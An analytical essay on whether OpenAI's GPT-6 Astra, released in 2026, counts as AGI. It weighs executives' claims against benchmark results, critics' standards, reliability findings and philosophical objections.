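OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left others to decide for themselves.

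Brockman was looser still in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had turned out to be a "blurry thing". It might have been the previous model, Astra, or the next one, but somewhere in there "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast of what people will think, so it could come true even if their thresholds were bad ones.

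Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman gave a reason for choosing Astra: he thought computer use, a model's ability to operate a computer as a person does, could count as the start of the AGI era. Until recently, a model could work with a program only if a programmer had written a connector for it, and many programs had none. A model that can read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard can in principle work with any program.

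This argument about breadth is better than Huang's, but it shows that Astra can attempt almost any task people do on a computer, not that it can complete them all. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. Astra was much faster than OpenAI's previous model but still failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

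In a post on X the same week, also printed in the Tribune, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, and mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that trained Astra and another 400,000 on the way. He gave no definition or test of AGI. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* describes the claim as an attempt to sell the next generation of chips.

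OpenAI also had a financial motive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to go public at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but had also said it was "sort of" here. A motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Marcus also has a reputation at stake, since he has spent years predicting that this kind of AI would fall short.

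Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, tested Brockman's claim against OpenAI's own definitions. The charter's definition, about economically valuable work, depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to pay for, so a change in the labour market could make an unchanged system count as AGI. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra wasn't AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That seems to go a little too far, because without a stable definition nobody can say whether Astra is AGI.

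### Astra against the published tests

Unlike Brockman and Huang, the AGI Society, which runs the field's main academic conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The Society published its comparison on 10 September and began by saying that no test is generally accepted.

The evidence for Astra was strongest on tests with exact scoring. Astra got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and its ARC-AGI-3 scores were either very good or nearly perfect, depending on the harness. It did far worse on long practical tasks, scoring 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets jobs at a computer's command line, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, which has a human baseline, these scores don't show how well a person would do.

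For two famous tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something its designers can't explain by its design. This comes close to checking for AHI in the source sense, since the result depends on whether the makers were responsible for what the machine produced. But the test was written for programs whose workings people understood. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces its output, so a language model could pass with even a dull poem.

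Other tests on the society's list require things that nobody had directly tried with Astra. The Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's house, the Robot Student Test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid for. The lack of a result doesn't mean that Astra failed, although a model without a body couldn't pass the Coffee Test.

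The society pointed out that a different and more capable internal model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims, and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Abilities spread over several systems don't make any one of them general. The same applies to the evidence in the *Nature* commentary, where GPT-4.5 passed for human in the Turing test but later models won the olympiad medals.

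### Did the critics move the goalposts?

The society's list includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose for a bet. They agreed that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Marcus referred to the list when he answered Huang.

Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a short biography without inventing anything. Three others require books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. A system needs to complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, so it must do at least one of those three. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

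Forrester has a point that the bet sets a much higher standard than the definition, since very few well-educated adults could write a Pulitzer-winning book. But it isn't quite fair to say that Marcus changed his standard, because the bet dates from the end of 2024, before the definition and long before Astra. He has two standards, and he used the harder one against Huang. He also didn't dismiss Astra. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, which was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that reports suggested a genuine advance.

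Astra can arguably do some of the tasks on the list already. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this, although its games are much simpler than most. Another is to translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Astra did for at least one very hard proof.

Walsh's objection sets a much lower standard. He said he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but his test is strict in another way, because a single such failure would rule out AGI, and most definitions, including DeepMind's levels, allow some failures. His stronger point is that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new puzzles, which is one part of intelligence. He said the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

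Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, published some months before Astra, made the most systematic case against the claim that AGI has arrived. Todd tested current models against DeepMind's levels, OpenAI's charter, the Hendrycks score and a definition from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and found that they met none of them. They fell short on DeepMind's scale mainly because Todd compared them with skilled people. Beating a person picked at random isn't very interesting, Todd argues, because employers don't hire people at random. Todd therefore kept DeepMind's rating of the models as "emerging" rather than "competent".

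Todd listed things that models then did worse than almost any human:

- managing something that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding their way around simple websites, or flying a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, for example when running a vending machine
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be

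Some of this is already out of date, because Astra's computer use directly improved on the second item, at least for websites. But nothing published shows that Astra has caught up on the rest, and when Epoch AI tried Astra's successor on Epoch AI's own work in November, it did none of the tasks to the standard expected of an employee. Todd's overall verdict probably still holds under OpenAI's charter. It is less certain under DeepMind's levels, because nobody has compared the models of late 2026 with skilled adults on a broad set of tasks.

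Some people say that current models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right software around them. Todd replies that if nobody has built that software, nobody has built AGI. Todd is right about whole systems, but the adapter results on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly that can change.

The novelist Robin Sloan avoids nearly all of this in *Winter Garden* by reading the term plainly and treating "general" as the important word. Sloan argues that AGI is here because each earlier landmark in AI did only the job it was trained for, while language models can do many. This is a good use of the term, but it drops the comparison with humans that nearly everyone else relies on, so Sloan and Todd can both be right about the same model.

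### Confident when it shouldn't be

Reliability is a separate complaint from breadth, since a system could attempt every task and get a tenth of them badly wrong. In their reply to the *Nature* commentary, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment, which Quattrociocchi worked on, where people and language models rated how trustworthy news sources were. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models gave firm answers even when the material they were reading was explicitly uncertain.

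This is a better answer to Chen and colleagues than the complaint that models make things up, since people do that too, as the commentary says. But a professor asked about something outside their field usually knows that their knowledge is limited, as one commenter at Daily Nous pointed out, and a reader can take that into account. The experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the difference may have changed considerably since then.

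Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. They find this hard to reconcile with AGI. The evidence is fairly weak, because the estimate is older than the models in dispute and productivity depends on how fast companies adopt a technology as well as on how good it is.

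### Does a notebook count as learning?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, told Brockman that for him AGI had "some connection to learning", whereas a language model had learned and then stopped. Thompson asked whether writing things down was enough, or whether AGI would need a model that never stops learning.

Brockman thought it was a detail whether a system's memory sits in the model's connection strengths or in a scratchpad where it writes notes to itself. To him, it mattered whether the system learns from its user and adapts to their needs, and he said that notes had gone much further than anyone expected two years earlier.

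Brockman is right that where a memory is stored doesn't matter in itself, since a person can legitimately rely on a good diary. But some things are much easier to write down than others. "The client likes short emails" fits in a notebook, while a chess grandmaster could fill a hundred notebooks without turning a beginner into a grandmaster. So the question for Astra is whether it gets better at a job over months, as an employee does, or only better informed about it. Brockman offered no evidence on that, and DeepMind's researchers found that this was one of the faculties that lacked good tests.

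David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, suggested comparing models with people who have memory disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave someone unable to form lasting new memories. Duffy doesn't think such a person has lost their general intelligence. This is a good objection to the view that intelligence strictly requires continued learning. It doesn't work against definitions like Legg's, which are based on what people can typically do, because a severe memory disorder isn't typical.

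### Real intelligence or a simulation

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the *Nature* commentary at the root. He thinks no performance, however good, could show that a machine is intelligent. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A good definition has to separate the real thing from an imitation. "A yellow metal" is a bad definition of gold because pyrite, or fool's gold, fits it too.
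2. Chen and colleagues define intelligence by the tasks a system can do, and a good enough imitation could do the same tasks. So passing their tests doesn't show that a system is intelligent.
3. Computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. The word "love" usually goes with the idea of love, so a program that tracks the word can write sensible sentences without having the idea.
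4. Whatever a computer does is therefore a simulation of intelligence, in the way that a stage magician's act is a simulation of magic. Better tricks only make it more convincing.

Step 2 is logically sound. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which needs more defence than Feser gives it in the post. Brain cells also respond to physical signals and not to meanings, yet people understand things. A reader of his blog asked how people come to grasp meaning if everything they learn from reaches them physically. Feser's answer, which he develops elsewhere, depends on the view that the human intellect isn't purely physical. Anyone who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept that machines must lack what brains have.

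One difficulty with the comparison to stage magic is that some simulations produce real results. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, and a computer that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet. But a computer that simulates arithmetic gets a real total, and one that simulates mathematical reasoning can produce a valid new proof. Feser would say that the computer still didn't understand the proof, and he could be right, but the proof would be valid either way.

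Feser's older writing clearly states AHI in the source sense, although he doesn't use the phrase. Mind Matters (2019) quotes him comparing an electronic computer with one made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. He says that apart from what its designers intend, the toy computer is only sticks moving about, and the intelligence "is all in the designers and users". This follows naturally from step 3, because if the machine doesn't grasp meaning but its output is meaningful, the meaning has to come from people.

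Maudlin reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Feser's view of the mind. He describes a giant look-up table, much like Block's machine, and says that only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him that a language model was intelligent, he said output alone could not. He would want to know that the model worked in something like the way people do.

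That is a reasonable demand, but the look-up table supports it less than Maudlin thinks, because nobody wrote the unit distance proof in advance. If the inference from behaviour should use all the available information, as he says, it should also take this into account.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a testable version of the argument, saying that models depend heavily on "human scaffolding" to set tasks, judge results and correct errors. That was a fair description in February, but it is becoming less true. Axios reports that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. If Brockman's account to Stratechery is accurate, many of the instructions that OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote to show its models how to do things properly now make Astra perform worse. He compared them to training wheels, which help at first and then get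 in the way.

Another of Brockman's stories is harder to interpret. OpenAI used a model to improve the design of its own chip, and with a month left before a deadline, the engineers let it keep making changes without stopping to understand them all. They later found that it had made a number of improvements that were already on their list but that they would never have got round to. The model wasn't copying the list, as far as Brockman said, but people had thought of the ideas first, and the model mostly supplied the time to carry them out.

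### Where the edge is

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Its edge is vague, so people can argue about whether Santa Cruz belongs to it, though Oakland clearly does. The comparison helps sort the critics, since some are arguing about where AGI begins and others think current approaches to AI won't lead to it.

| What is in dispute | Who disputes it | What could settle it |
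|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Walsh, Todd, Marcus, Story | an agreed list of tasks and an agreed group of people to compare with |
| Reliability | Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Freschi | error rates in unsupervised work, next to those of people doing the same work |
| Learning after release | Todd, Thompson | measuring whether a system improves at a job over months |
| Goals of its own | Conner | a decision about whether intelligence needs them |
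| Whether human intelligence is general | Easwaran, *Turing cycles* | a definition of "general" that doesn't mention people |
| Whose intelligence it is | Feser, Maudlin | for both of them, nothing in the machine's output |

Only Feser and Maudlin base their case on something like AHI in the source sense, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues use it as one argument among several. The likeness sense appears in Easwaran's comment and in *Turing cycles*, but neither claims that models are too human-like to be general. Freschi makes the opposite complaint, that models' mistakes aren't human enough. Most of the dispute is about thresholds and which abilities to count.

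Irving's comparison is limited because a traveller can be in only one place at a time, whereas a current model is well inside the city for mathematics and still some way out for running a six-month project. Averaging the two doesn't give its location. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly not human-level in most. People now mean such different things by the term that it no longer conveys even a rough idea.

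Todd also prefers more precise milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research, and gave that one about a 25 per cent chance of being reached before 2029. But Todd still thinks it matters where people draw the line for AGI. An AI that does less than people can is a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that does nearly everything they can is more like a large number of new workers and could change the economy far faster. Someone who hears that AGI is already here and sees that life is much the same may conclude there was never much to prepare for.
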